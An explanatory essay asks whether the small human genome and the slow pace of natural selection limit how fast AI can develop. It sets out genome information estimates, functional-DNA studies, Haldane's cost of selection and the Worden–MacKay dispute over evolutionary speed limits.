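# Do genome size and the pace of evolution limit how fast AI can develop?

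## The argument and the terms it uses

The human genome, the full set of DNA that a person inherits, holds less than a gigabyte of information. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares that amount to about an hour of streaming video. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to shape the genome. A child born with it learns a language in a few years and has most adult abilities by about age twenty.

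People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. Some expect that machines will need a very long time to reach human abilities, because the human brain took a very long time to evolve. Others think a well-designed learner can reach those abilities quickly, because humans do so with a small genome and a short childhood.

### Two arguments from the same facts

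The slow reading runs as follows.

1. Human abilities rest mostly on what natural selection built into the brain.
2. Natural selection builds slowly.
3. An AI with human abilities must acquire the same things, or something equivalent.
4. Therefore AI will take a long time to reach human abilities.

The best-known version of the idea behind the first premise comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec held that the sensory and motor parts of the brain carry an immense store of evolutionary experience, and that abstract reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) used this idea to predict that AI should have most trouble with skills that are old in evolutionary time and mattered greatly for survival, such as perception and movement. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested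 the pattern. Researchers who cite it tend to overlook the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and the many that are hard for both. Vision also fits the pattern poorly, since animals have had eyes for a very long time, yet machine recognition of objects improved abruptly around 2012. One case cannot refute a tendency, but this one shows that the age of a skill does not determine how long engineers need to reproduce it.

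Another version of the slow reading concerns computing power. In *Eric Baum*, which discusses the computer scientist Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?*, the physicist Hsu (2009) complained that most estimates cover the computing power needed to simulate a brain and ignore the amount needed to evolve one. Hsu made a crude estimate of the amount needed for evolution, and the outlook for AI seemed poor even if computers kept improving at their historical pace. The online post *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable* argues more cautiously that evolution, the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, required enormous resources, which makes it more likely that AI will too.

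The conclusion follows only with a fourth premise, that AI developers cannot acquire these things much faster or with far fewer resources than natural selection did. Hsu saw a possible way around it, to "cheat" by emulating the brain that nature has already produced.

The fast reading starts from the other end.

1. The genome is small, so a person inherits little information.
2. Most of what an adult knows, that adult learned in about twenty years.
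3. Therefore a compact learner can gain human abilities quickly, and a machine could be such a learner.

Erdil supports the step from the genome to learning with what he calls the "genome information bottleneck argument". The genome is far too small to record the strength of every connection in the brain. It can record only general features, such as the brain's layout, how it learns and some basic instincts, so the brain has to adjust its connections in detail during life. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026).

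This argument also has a gap, because a learner with a short description may still be very hard to find. Baum described the mind as a compact program, much as in the fast reading, and the difficulty of finding that program made Hsu pessimistic. Someone can therefore accept both premises of the fast reading and still expect slow progress.

### Bits, DNA and natural selection

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A coin toss gives one bit, and each additional bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Eight bits make a byte, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

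DNA is a long molecule shaped like a twisted ladder, with base pairs as its rungs. Each base pair takes one of four values, which two yes-or-no answers can identify, so it can hold at most two bits. It holds less where neighbouring base pairs make it predictable, as in a stretch that repeats the same short sequence. Not every base pair matters to the organism. The functional genome is the part of the DNA whose sequence affects survival or reproduction and is maintained by natural selection.

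Parents pass on their DNA with occasional copying errors, called mutations, and some of these change how many offspring their carriers leave. Through natural selection, mutations that raise this number tend to spread over the generations, while those that lower it tend to disappear. This feedback is coarse because an animal lives or dies with all of its genes at once, and its death does not show which gene was at fault.

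### Neural networks and their training

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, loosely comparable to the strengths of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Zador counts N thresholds and N² connection strengths in a network of N units that all connect to one another, for a total of N + N² parameters. As the network grows, the connections hold nearly all of its information.

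Training usually begins with random parameters. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates a small change to each parameter that would reduce the network's errors, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this as an important contrast with evolution. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, while natural selection can only alter a small genome from which a whole brain must then grow.

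A language model first goes through pretraining, the largest stage, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Pretraining comes first because a model that never produces a good answer earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy met this problem in OpenAI's early years, on a project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with Patel, he recalled that rewards were too rare for the agents to make progress, and said that today's versions work because they start from a pretrained language model.

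The usual unit for the amount of computation in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

### Priors and sample efficiency

A prior is what a learner assumes, explicitly or through its structure, before it sees any data. Zador's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but a polynomial of degree four, a curve with five adjustable coefficients, can pass through all four points and continue to any number, including 42. Both answers fit the data, so a learner that chooses between them must rely on a prior, such as a preference for simple rules.

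Every learner needs some preference of this kind. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any learning method will do badly on some kinds of data, so a method that does well in the actual world must suit that world in some way. A suitable assumption can be built into a network's wiring. For example, convolutional networks, which process images, use the same connections on every part of a picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle, so the network doesn't need to learn it from examples.

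Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Good priors raise it, so comparisons can easily mislead. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the measure is poorly defined until one specifies the priors. The same design can need far more data when it starts from random parameters than when it starts from a well-trained state.

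People need far less text than language models do, and the essay describes two writers who draw different conclusions from this gap. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that much better algorithms are yet to be found, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI. (Byrnes replied that this guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does.) Yarrow Bouchard infers that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Both think current methods lack something fundamental, but they disagree about how long it will take to find, which cannot be inferred from the gap.

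### The outer loop and the inner loop

Zador describes animal intelligence as the product of two nested processes. The outer loop is evolution, which acts over generations, with the number of offspring serving as a reward. The inner loop is the learning an animal does in its lifetime. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, follows a single generation through both loops. The animals are born, learn continually, and die. The next generation inherits their genes but not most of what they learned.

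Some behaviour comes almost entirely from the outer loop. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. Other abilities need both loops. Rats have "place cells", nerve cells that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. A young rat forms a map from these cells the first time it explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, though what goes on the map depends on where the rat lives.

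The genome therefore has to supply a starting point as well as a way of learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience might help make AI safe, lists both innate priors and learning mechanisms among the genome's contents. These must fit into a genome whose capacity is small compared with the description of a brain's connections, a mismatch called the genomic bottleneck. Zador concludes that in large brains the genome must encode wiring rules, which development then follows, because a list of the connections would not fit.

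In AI, the outer loop is research, in which people try designs, training methods and datasets, and keep what works. The inner loop is the resulting system's learning. Pretraining doesn't fit neatly into either. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), another of Patel's interviews, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, placed it somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He reasoned that language models start from random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain already has its regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to run. Patel objected that evolution does not really pass on knowledge, only an algorithm for finding it. Karpathy agreed that the point was subtle, and answered that pretraining fills the model with facts and, separately,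 builds the internal machinery that lets it pick up new patterns from the text in front of it.

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the huge amount of data it requires is not evidence that machines learn badly, and the comparison with a child should begin only after pretraining ends. If it corresponds to childhood, machines learn far less efficiently from data than children do.

### Content, rate and computation

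Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities: how much information a genome or a network can store (content), how much it can gain per unit of time (rate), and how much work the search takes (computation). A combination lock shows how they differ. Four dials with ten digits each allow 10,000 codes, so the right code contains about 13 bits. Someone guessing blindly may need all 10,000 attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 attempts are enough, and the code still contains 13 bits. A hundred people with identical copies of the lock that doesn't click could divide the codes among themselves and finish in a hundredth of the time, but they would make as many attempts in total as one person would.

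On the fast reading, low information content implies a short search. The silent lock is a counterexample, because its combination is short but can take a long time to find. On the slow reading, the fact that one search was slow implies that all searches are. That doesn't hold for the lock with clicking dials, which can be opened quickly because each click reveals a correct digit.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguishes the limit on how fast a species can gain genetic information from the limit on how much it can maintain. The speed limit arises because selection works only through differences in who survives and breeds, which restricts how much information a population can gain per generation. The complexity bound arises because copying errors keep damaging functional DNA, and selection must keep removing them. A species at its complexity bound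 can still gain new adaptations while losing old ones, so multiplying the speed limit by the age of its lineage would overstate how much information its genome holds. Yudkowsky withdrew his figure for the bound after a simulation failed to reproduce it, but the distinction does not depend on that figure.

### What would test each premise

The claim that people inherit little depends on how much information the genome carries and how much of the DNA is functional. It also depends on what a small set of wiring rules can specify about a brain, since a short rule may produce a lot of useful structure. The claim that adults learned most of what they know depends on how much data a child takes in.

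That last question also bears on the slow reading. If people need less data than machines because they inherit good priors, then human abilities depend heavily on what selection built. If the inheritance is too small to explain the difference, something else must explain it, perhaps the way the brain learns. The premise that selection builds slowly is about rate, which population genetics can estimate.

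Whether AI development must be as slow as evolution depends mainly on computation. Some forecasters estimate what advanced AI will require by using a quantity from biology, called a biological anchor. One such anchor is all the computation that evolution performed. Comparing the information gained in one training step with the information gained in one generation tests whether there is any reason for the two processes to keep the same pace. Engineers can also copy a finished system, pass on what it has learned and change its design on purpose. If these advantages are large enough, the conclusion that AI must develop slowly fails even if its premises about human biology are true.

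## How much information the human genome carries

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair can hold two bits, so the whole copy can hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person inherits two copies, one from each parent, but the second adds little information because the two differ at only roughly one base pair in a thousand. A list of those differences would take about 5 megabytes.

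The 775-megabyte figure measures only the genome's capacity. Biologists have long disagreed about how much of the DNA matters to the organism, with estimates ranging from a few percent to 80 percent.

### The share that natural selection maintains

Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) looked for this effect in insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove base pairs. They lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distances between neighbouring insertions and deletions. Where these mutations do no harm, they fall more or less at random, so the researchers could predict how many long stretches without them would occur by chance. The genomes had more of these stretches than predicted, and the size of the excess gives an estimate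 of how much DNA is functional.

A comparison between two species finds only the DNA that has stayed functional in both since their last common ancestor. For humans and mice, that is about 69 million base pairs, or 2.2 percent of the human genome. Humans and horses, whose genomes have diverged less, share about 111 million, and dogs and ferrets about 136 million. Rands and colleagues fitted a curve to such pairs and extended it to a divergence of zero, as if comparing humans with themselves. They estimated that 8.2 percent of the human genome is functional (range 7.1 to 9.2 percent). That is 253 million base pairs, or about 63 megabytes.

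The extension to zero is the weak point because it relies on an estimate of how quickly DNA gains and loses functions. This turnover is slow in the DNA that codes for proteins and much faster elsewhere, where half of the functional DNA turns over in about 130 million years. The researchers could not rule out that they had overestimated the speed of turnover, in which case 8.2 percent is too high.

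In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025), Di, Ramesh and colleagues avoided the problem by studying differences among living people. Harmful mutations seldom become common, so an excess of rare variants in some part of the genome is a sign of selection there. They inferred that 7 to 9 percent of mutations in noncoding DNA, which does not code for proteins, are harmful. Most of these lower a carrier's expected number of offspring by less than one part in a thousand. A share of mutations is not quite the same as a share of base pairs, but the two methods use different data and give encouragingly similar results. Di and colleagues also cite a comparison of 240 mammal species that gave 10.7 percent.

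Two studies from 2026 give reasons to think these figures could be too high or too low. Barroso and Ragsdale (2026), in *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, found that mutations appear to be rarer in noncoding DNA classed as conserved. If so, some of this DNA may look conserved only because it seldom mutates, although the pattern could also come from errors in measuring mutation rates. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* (2026), a study of the worm *C. elegans*, found that selection removed most large rearrangements, even those outside genes. This suggests that the functional share may be larger than studies of single-base changes imply. For example, the length of the DNA between a gene and its switch might matter even if its sequence does not.

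Such a spacer would add very little information. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, separates "literal" DNA, in which the order of the base pairs matters, from "indifferent" DNA, which only has to be present. A literal stretch of 1,000 base pairs can hold 2,000 bits, but if only its length matters, about ten bits are enough to describe it. The worm result could therefore raise the estimated share of DNA that does something useful without much changing the estimated amount of information in the genome.

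### How many harmful mutations a population can bear

The mutation rate also limits how much of the genome can be functional. According to *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014), each child is born with 70 to 150 new mutations. More of these are harmful if more of the genome is functional, and selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise.

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, put this into a formula. Let n be the number of functional sites and μ the rate of harmful mutation per site per generation. The average fitness of the population, relative to someone with no harmful mutations at all, is then

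w = (1 − 2μ)ⁿ

and each person must have 1/w children to keep the population from shrinking. Graur took two children per person, or four per couple, as the most that human populations could have sustained. With the lowest plausible value of μ, the requirement reaches this level when about 15 percent of the genome is functional. At 80 percent, each couple would need 102 children, of whom all but two would die or fail to reproduce. (The PubMed abstract of *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives the limit as 25 percent, while the full text has 15.)

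Graur's calculation depends on a comparison with a person who has no harmful mutations. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) object that no such person has ever lived. Even if only 5 percent of the genome were functional, the chance of such a person would be about e⁻³²⁰. They instead used the fittest person likely to appear in a population of a billion. If the whole genome were functional and each harmful mutation reduced fitness by 0.1 percent when inherited from both parents, that person would have to be 1.88 times as fit as the average, which is easily possible. If each mutation reduced fitness by 1 percent, the factor would rise to 7.39. The ceiling thus depends heavily on how harmful the typical mutation is, a quantity that cancels out of Graur's formula.

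Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think that Graur counted sites twice. Correcting this and using a more likely mutation rate, his method gives an upper limit of between 2 and 10 percent for the functional share of the genome. The lower end of that range is well below the share estimated by comparing species, which suggests that the method is too strict. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on the actual share and accept many of the criticisms of the 80 percent figure.

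### What ENCODE counted

That figure comes from ENCODE, a large project to map the activity of human DNA. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, combined 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types and assigned a biochemical function to 80.4 percent of the genome. A stretch of DNA counted as functional if at least one cell type copied it into RNA, the molecule that carries working copies of DNA, or showed another reproducible sign of activity there. Cells copied 62 percent of the genome into RNA, and chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA covered 56.1 percent, with much overlap. The strictest measure counted only the spots where regulatory proteins appear to touch the DNA and gave 8.5 percent.

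Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that selection conserves less than 10 percent of the genome, so on ENCODE's count at least 70 percent would have to keep its function indefinitely with nothing to protect it from mutation. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, replied that measures of conservation are circular. The standard for DNA without a function is often the remains of transposons, pieces of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome, but whether those remains have a function is part of the question. This objection is weaker against Rands and colleagues, who found much the same divergence between species when they instead used changes within genes that leave the protein unaltered as the standard.

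In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014), Kellis, Wold and other ENCODE scientists later conceded that biochemical activity alone cannot prove function. The protein GATA1, for instance, has to bind certain switches in developing red blood cells, but it also binds many other places where nobody has detected an effect. They also noted that the evolutionary test can hardly detect functions that are new in humans. The project's 2020 summary, *Perspectives on ENCODE*, referred to "candidate" regulatory elements. Other definitions give intermediate estimates. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) combined 22 kinds of evidence and classed 33.3 percent of the genome as functional.

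| What is counted | Share of the genome | Size at two bits per base pair |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 100% | 775 MB |
| Any biochemical activity (ENCODE Project Consortium) | 80.4% | 623 MB |
| Ceiling from harmful mutations (Graur) | 15% | 116 MB |
| Under selection in humans now (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% | 63 MB |
| Under selection in both humans and mice (Rands and colleagues) | 2.2% | 17 MB |
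| Codes for proteins (ENCODE Project Consortium) | 1.22% | 9.5 MB |

The 8.2 percent row corresponds to the functional genome. Even ENCODE's count is below a gigabyte, so the premise that people inherit little information through their DNA doesn't depend on whether that count is right.

### Capacity, compressed length and meaningful content

Compression offers another way to measure information, since predictable text takes less space to store. The best programs for DNA need about 1.6 bits per base pair, which reduces the genome to roughly 620 megabytes. This saving is surprisingly small, given that nearly half the genome consists of recognisable repeats. But the repeats are old, and random mutations have made each copy different. Random mutations cannot be predicted, so they take up space even when they make no difference to the organism, and they would account for most of a compressed genome.

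The genome's meaningful content is smaller than either number, and probably smaller than 63 megabytes, because many changes to functional DNA do no harm. In a protein-coding gene, each group of three base pairs specifies one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal. Choosing among these 21 options takes 4.4 bits, but three base pairs can hold six. By this count, the protein-coding DNA holds about 7 megabytes instead of 9.5. The short sites where regulatory proteins attach often work with several different sequences, so they too hold less than two bits per base pair.

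Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raised a deeper problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He thought Yudkowsky had mixed up two senses of information. Suppose a programmer deliberately sets at most K bits of a program, and the rest are random or follow mechanically from earlier bits. In one sense, the program contains at most K bits of meaningful information. But every bit may affect what the program does, and an engineer who inspected it would count far more than K meaningful bits. Aaronson doubted that anyone could rebuild the program from a K-bit summary, because the program also depends on the random bits.

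Yudkowsky agreed that functional DNA can outgrow the information that selection has supplied. For example, when a gene is duplicated and the two copies diverge, the organism gains a second working protein that selection didn't have to build from nothing. But he maintained that selection must keep protecting every base pair that matters, wherever it came from. The two positions are compatible, because the number of functional base pairs limits what a child inherits through DNA, while the number of deliberate choices in Aaronson's analogy corresponds to what selection contributed. A genome could hold 63 megabytes of working sequence even if selection supplied much less.

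### The brain, and the difference from chimpanzees

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the functional genome concerns the brain. About four in five protein-coding genes are active there, but most of them are also active in other organs, and many do basic jobs that any cell needs, so counting them all would overstate the brain's share. Counting only the genes that are active nowhere else would leave out much of what builds the brain. Regulatory DNA is even harder to assign. Rands and colleagues estimated that some 70 million base pairs under selection match none of the functional categories they examined, and suggested that some of these may work in tissues or at stages of development that ENCODE had not sampled. For the brain, 63 megabytes is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

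The difference between humans and chimpanzees is smaller and easier to bound. The first comparison of the two genomes, in 2005, found about 35 million single-base differences, a little over 1 percent of the genome, and about five million insertions and deletions. Roughly half of these changes happened in the human lineage. If the single-base changes fell evenly across the genome, about 1.4 million of them lie in functional DNA, and listing them with their positions would take about 2 megabytes. Selection removes harmful changes, so the true number is probably lower, and many of the remaining changes have nothing to do with the brain.

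This count leaves out insertions and deletions, as well as DNA that the common ancestor already had but that gained a function later. If the human and chimpanzee lines split 6 or 7 million years ago, the turnover rate that Rands and colleagues estimated implies that about 8 million base pairs, or another 2 megabytes, gained a function this way on the human line. Such recent functions do occur. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) used data from 141,456 people to show that selection in humans still protects regulatory DNA conserved only among primates. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the inherited difference between a chimpanzee's mind and a human one takes at most a few megabytes to record.

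### Inheritance outside the DNA sequence

Jose (2018), in *Replicating and Cycling Stores of Information Perpetuate Life*, describes two stores of information that a fertilised egg inherits. One is the DNA sequence, which cells copy at every division. The other is the arrangement of molecules in the egg, which changes as the body develops and returns to a similar state at the start of the next generation. DNA can't act without other molecules. For example, a gene that is switched on by its own protein needs some of that protein to be present at the start.

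The single-celled organism *Paramecium* shows that structure can be inherited without any change in DNA. Its surface has rows of tiny hairs, all facing the same way. In a strain that swam with a twist, researchers found four rows facing backwards, and the defect was still there after about 300 generations. The defect began when one cell kept a reversed patch of another's surface after mating. New rows form on the pattern of the old ones, so the cell's descendants inherited the reversed rows. Researchers later produced the same effect by grafting.

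How much information this adds in animals is unknown. A full description of the egg, down to the position of each molecule, would give an upper limit, but not a useful one, because most of that detail cannot matter. Jose notes that *Stentor*, another single-celled organism, can regrow all its structures from 1/27 of its volume. The mother's DNA also determines part of the egg's organisation, so that part would be counted twice. The egg has additional DNA in its mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, but this adds only about 4 kilobytes.

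In animals, the second store seems poorly suited to building up new adaptations over many generations, which is what matters most for an estimate of what people inherit about the world. Jose reports that changes outside the DNA sequence often vanish after a few generations, as the egg returns to its ancestral state. The egg's organisation works more like the computer on which a program runs. DNA is useless without it, so a full description of inheritance would have to include it, but there is no sign that it holds a large hidden stock of knowledge.

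### Whether genome size is a limit

Storage capacity does not limit how much information humans inherit through the genome. Humans appear to leave about nine tenths of their genome unused, which would be surprising if space were scarce. Animals can evidently carry many gigabytes of DNA, and some species have far more than humans with no obvious benefit. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues put the lungfish genome at 60 times the size of the human genome, though the usual figure for the marbled lungfish, about 130 billion base pairs, is about 42 times the human size. Among flowering plants, the largest genomes are about a thousand times the size of the smallest.

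The standard reply is that unused DNA doesn't need to be maintained. Functional DNA does, because copying errors in it can be harmful. These errors occur at a rate of about 1.2 per hundred million base pairs per generation. With 253 million functional base pairs in each of two copies, a child receives about six new mutations in functional DNA. If 40 percent of them are harmful, the share that Graur takes from experiments on proteins, each child receives between two and three harmful mutations. Ten times as much functional DNA would mean ten times as many harmful mutations, and selection would have to remove them all. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to reach his bound of 25 megabytes, which he has since withdrawn. The lungfish doesn't refute this reasoning, since most of its extra DNA may not need to be maintained either.

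It is less clear whether humans are near such a limit. Graur calculated that they are, and that more functional DNA would require impossibly large families. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues showed that a population can bear many more mutations if each does little harm, and Di and colleagues found that most harmful noncoding mutations are mild. But in a small population, chance decides the fate of mutations whose effects are weak enough, and the human population was small for most of its history. A piece of DNA that improved its carriers' fitness by one part in a million would decay, even if humans were far below the limit. The need to maintain DNA against mutation therefore excludes information that adds too little fitness per base pair, even if it sets no firm limit on the total.

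Children must learn to read even if their parents can, because learning changes the connections in a parent's brain, and no known mechanism translates those changes into the DNA of eggs or sperm. A skill can enter the genome only if mutations happen to produce some of it and selection then favours those mutations. This would also be true of a genome ten times as large. Neither the genome's space nor its upkeep explains why reading isn't inherited.

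## How fast natural selection can add information

Animals can have only so many offspring, which limits how strongly natural selection can act, and several biologists have concluded that a whole species can gain only about one bit of genetic information per generation. Other calculations put the limit hundreds or thousands of times higher, because sexual reproduction lets many genes improve at once.

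### The basic limit

Suppose each member of an asexual species has eight offspring, of which one, on average, survives to breed. A new genetic variant spreads fastest if every offspring that carries it survives and only the others die. Even then, its share of the population can grow at most eightfold per generation, which is three doublings. More generally, if one offspring in 2ᵇ survives, the share can double at most b times per generation.

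Each doubling is worth one bit. A variant carried by one individual in 1,024 has to double its share ten times to take over, and its victory picks out one possibility among 1,024, which is ten bits. Selection therefore supplies at most b bits per generation. If a couple has n children, of whom two replace their parents, then

b = log₂(n/2)

Selection can add up to one bit of information per generation if each couple has four children, and up to three bits if each has sixteen. Higher fertility helps little, since even two million eggs per pair of fish allow only 20 bits. According to Krakauer (2011), *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, a population must lose about N variants to gain log N of information about its environment.

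Real species should fall short of this ceiling because many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes. The remaining selection is also split among different genes. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky imagines two mutations spreading at the same time, one that gives its carriers 50 percent more offspring and one that gives them 1 percent more. Animals with only the first will usually outbreed animals with only the second, so the weaker mutation makes little progress.

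### Haldane's cost of selection and Kimura's estimate

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found that replacing one variant of a gene with a better one takes about the same number of deaths whether selection is strong or weak, unless selection is very intense. When selection is weak, fewer carriers of the old variant die in each generation, but the replacement takes more generations.

The calculation is easiest when each individual has one copy of the gene. Let p be the share of the population with the better variant and s its advantage. In each generation, selection kills a fraction s(1 − p) of the population, and p rises by sp(1 − p). Dividing the deaths by the progress gives 1/p, so s cancels out. Adding up the deaths from an initial share p₀ until the variant has taken over gives

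D = ln(1/p₀)

in multiples of the population size. A variant that starts in one individual in a million costs 13.8 times the population. The cost is usually higher in species with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 as typical. If a tenth of each generation dies for this reason, one replacement takes 300 generations.

The population geneticist Motoo Kimura turned deaths into bits. A variant that spreads from p₀ to the whole population gains log₂(1/p₀) bits, which is the cost D divided by ln 2. If Lₑ is the fitness that a population loses per generation through such replacements, the rate of gain is therefore

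H = Lₑ/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, put Lₑ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

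That total would fill 12.5 megabytes, but Kimura did not get it by measuring DNA. He took the pace of one replacement per 300 generations from Haldane, and derived Lₑ from the hypothesis that mutation rates and the dominance of genes evolve to keep the total burden on a population small. Together, the two rates imply about 87 bits per replacement, although changing one base pair alters at most two bits of stored sequence. The figures differ because Kimura defined information by how improbable a result would be without selection.

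Haldane's pace seemed too slow to explain the differences biologists observe between species, a conflict now known as Haldane's dilemma. According to the encyclopedia article *Haldane's dilemma*, a difference of 1,000 genes between two species might take 300,000 generations. Creationists used this figure to argue that humans and apes could have accumulated only 1,667 replacements in ten million years, far fewer than the real number of differences. Kimura later resolved much of the conflict. He calculated that mammals had replaced about one base pair every two years, and concluded that most of these changes must be neutral. Neutral changes spread by chance and require no selective deaths, so Haldane's limit does not apply to them.

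Haldane may also have set the limit too low for changes that do matter. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and found several ways to reduce the cost, such as fewer and larger replacements, but still thought it was high enough to keep most species from ever being fully adapted. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121*, a reply to the creationist argument, objects that Haldane assumed two replacements would take twice as long as one. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

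### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden gave the limit its best-known form in a 1995 paper. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to that paper, restates and defends the result.

Worden counts only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while all the members of another have blue, the second species has one bit more. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. Over the long run, the total across all of a species' organs and behaviours can grow by at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation. Faster growth is possible for short periods when a species recovers something it had lost. For example, a mole's descendants could regain eyes within a few generations if the genes for building them were still intact.

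Worden's formula is the same as the basic limit, but he argued that it also holds in sexual species. He conceded that his mathematics was not rigorous, and he expected any complication he had missed to make only a small difference.

Animals with brains have existed for some 100 million generations. Worden concludes that if a tenth of a bit per generation went into brain design, the whole design contains about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain began its rapid growth only about two million years ago, so he infers that at most a few percent of its design is new. The human brain would then be a larger version of one that other primates already had.

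### MacKay's counterargument

The physicist David MacKay challenged the one-bit limit in a 1999 paper and again in a 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Worden describes the model as follows.

1. A genome has G sites. Each site is either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is simply its number of good sites.
2. The sites start out random, so an average individual has G/2 good ones. Individuals vary around this average as the number of heads varies in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √G/2.
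3. The population doubles in each generation, and only the fitter half breeds. The average member of the fitter half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the average number of good sites rises by about 0.4√G.
4. Each child takes roughly half its sites from one parent and half from the other. This shuffling, called recombination, restores most of the variation that selection removed, so the next generation can gain about as much again.

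With G = 100 million sites, √G is 10,000 and the first generation gains about 4,000 good sites. Progress slows as bad sites become rare, but setting every site still takes on the order of √G generations, or about 20,000 with ideal shuffling. MacKay found that without recombination, the gain is at most about one bit per generation. Each child is then a copy of one parent apart from new mutations, so good sites that arise in different individuals can never come together.

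When a reader of *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* pointed him to MacKay, Yudkowsky questioned how the death of half the population could supply more than one bit. Answering this requires a way to measure the information that selection has put into a genome.

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), Watkins used a thought experiment to define how much information selection can put into a genome. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages to her colleague Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies may breed in each generation and finally releases them. Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The information that selection can put into the genome is the amount that Alice can tell Bob in this way. Bob may catch only one fly because otherwise Alice could put her message in the proportions of different flies, and no single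 fly would carry it.

If each of the G sites is good with a probability p just above one half, Watkins's measure gives roughly

I = 2.9 G (p − ½)²

In MacKay's model, the first generation of selection raises p from 0.5 to 0.50004. The 4,000 extra good sites add only 0.46 bits in total, which is within the one-bit limit. But the information grows with the square of the shift in p. After 100 generations, the shift is 100 times as large and the genome carries about 4,600 bits, an average of 46 per generation.

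The basic derivation leaves this out because it models a single type of genome that parents pass on whole, which can only become more common. Recombination keeps producing combinations of good sites that no earlier individual had, and small shifts happen at millions of sites at the same time.

### Whether the effects of genes add up

Worden replies that MacKay never properly defines the information he counts, and that his model is biologically absurd. Applying Watkins's measure to the same model largely answers the first objection, because the gain is still far above one bit per generation. The second objection is more serious. In MacKay's model any good site can make up for any bad one, but a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, and one failed enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions. Worden argues that one wrong detail can likewise ruin a complex organ.

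Some of these examples weaken the model less than Worden thinks. He says the effects of enzymes should at least multiply instead of adding, but if every good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individuals with the most good sites are still the fittest, and the same half of the population breeds. The model would break if a mutation helped in one genome and harmed in another.

Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. The right combination would arise by chance in only about one individual in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps, for example ten steps of 4 bits that each raise fitness by 2 percent. About one individual in 16 has the first step by chance, and it takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten such steps take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation,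 and Worden sees no way for recombination to speed this up.

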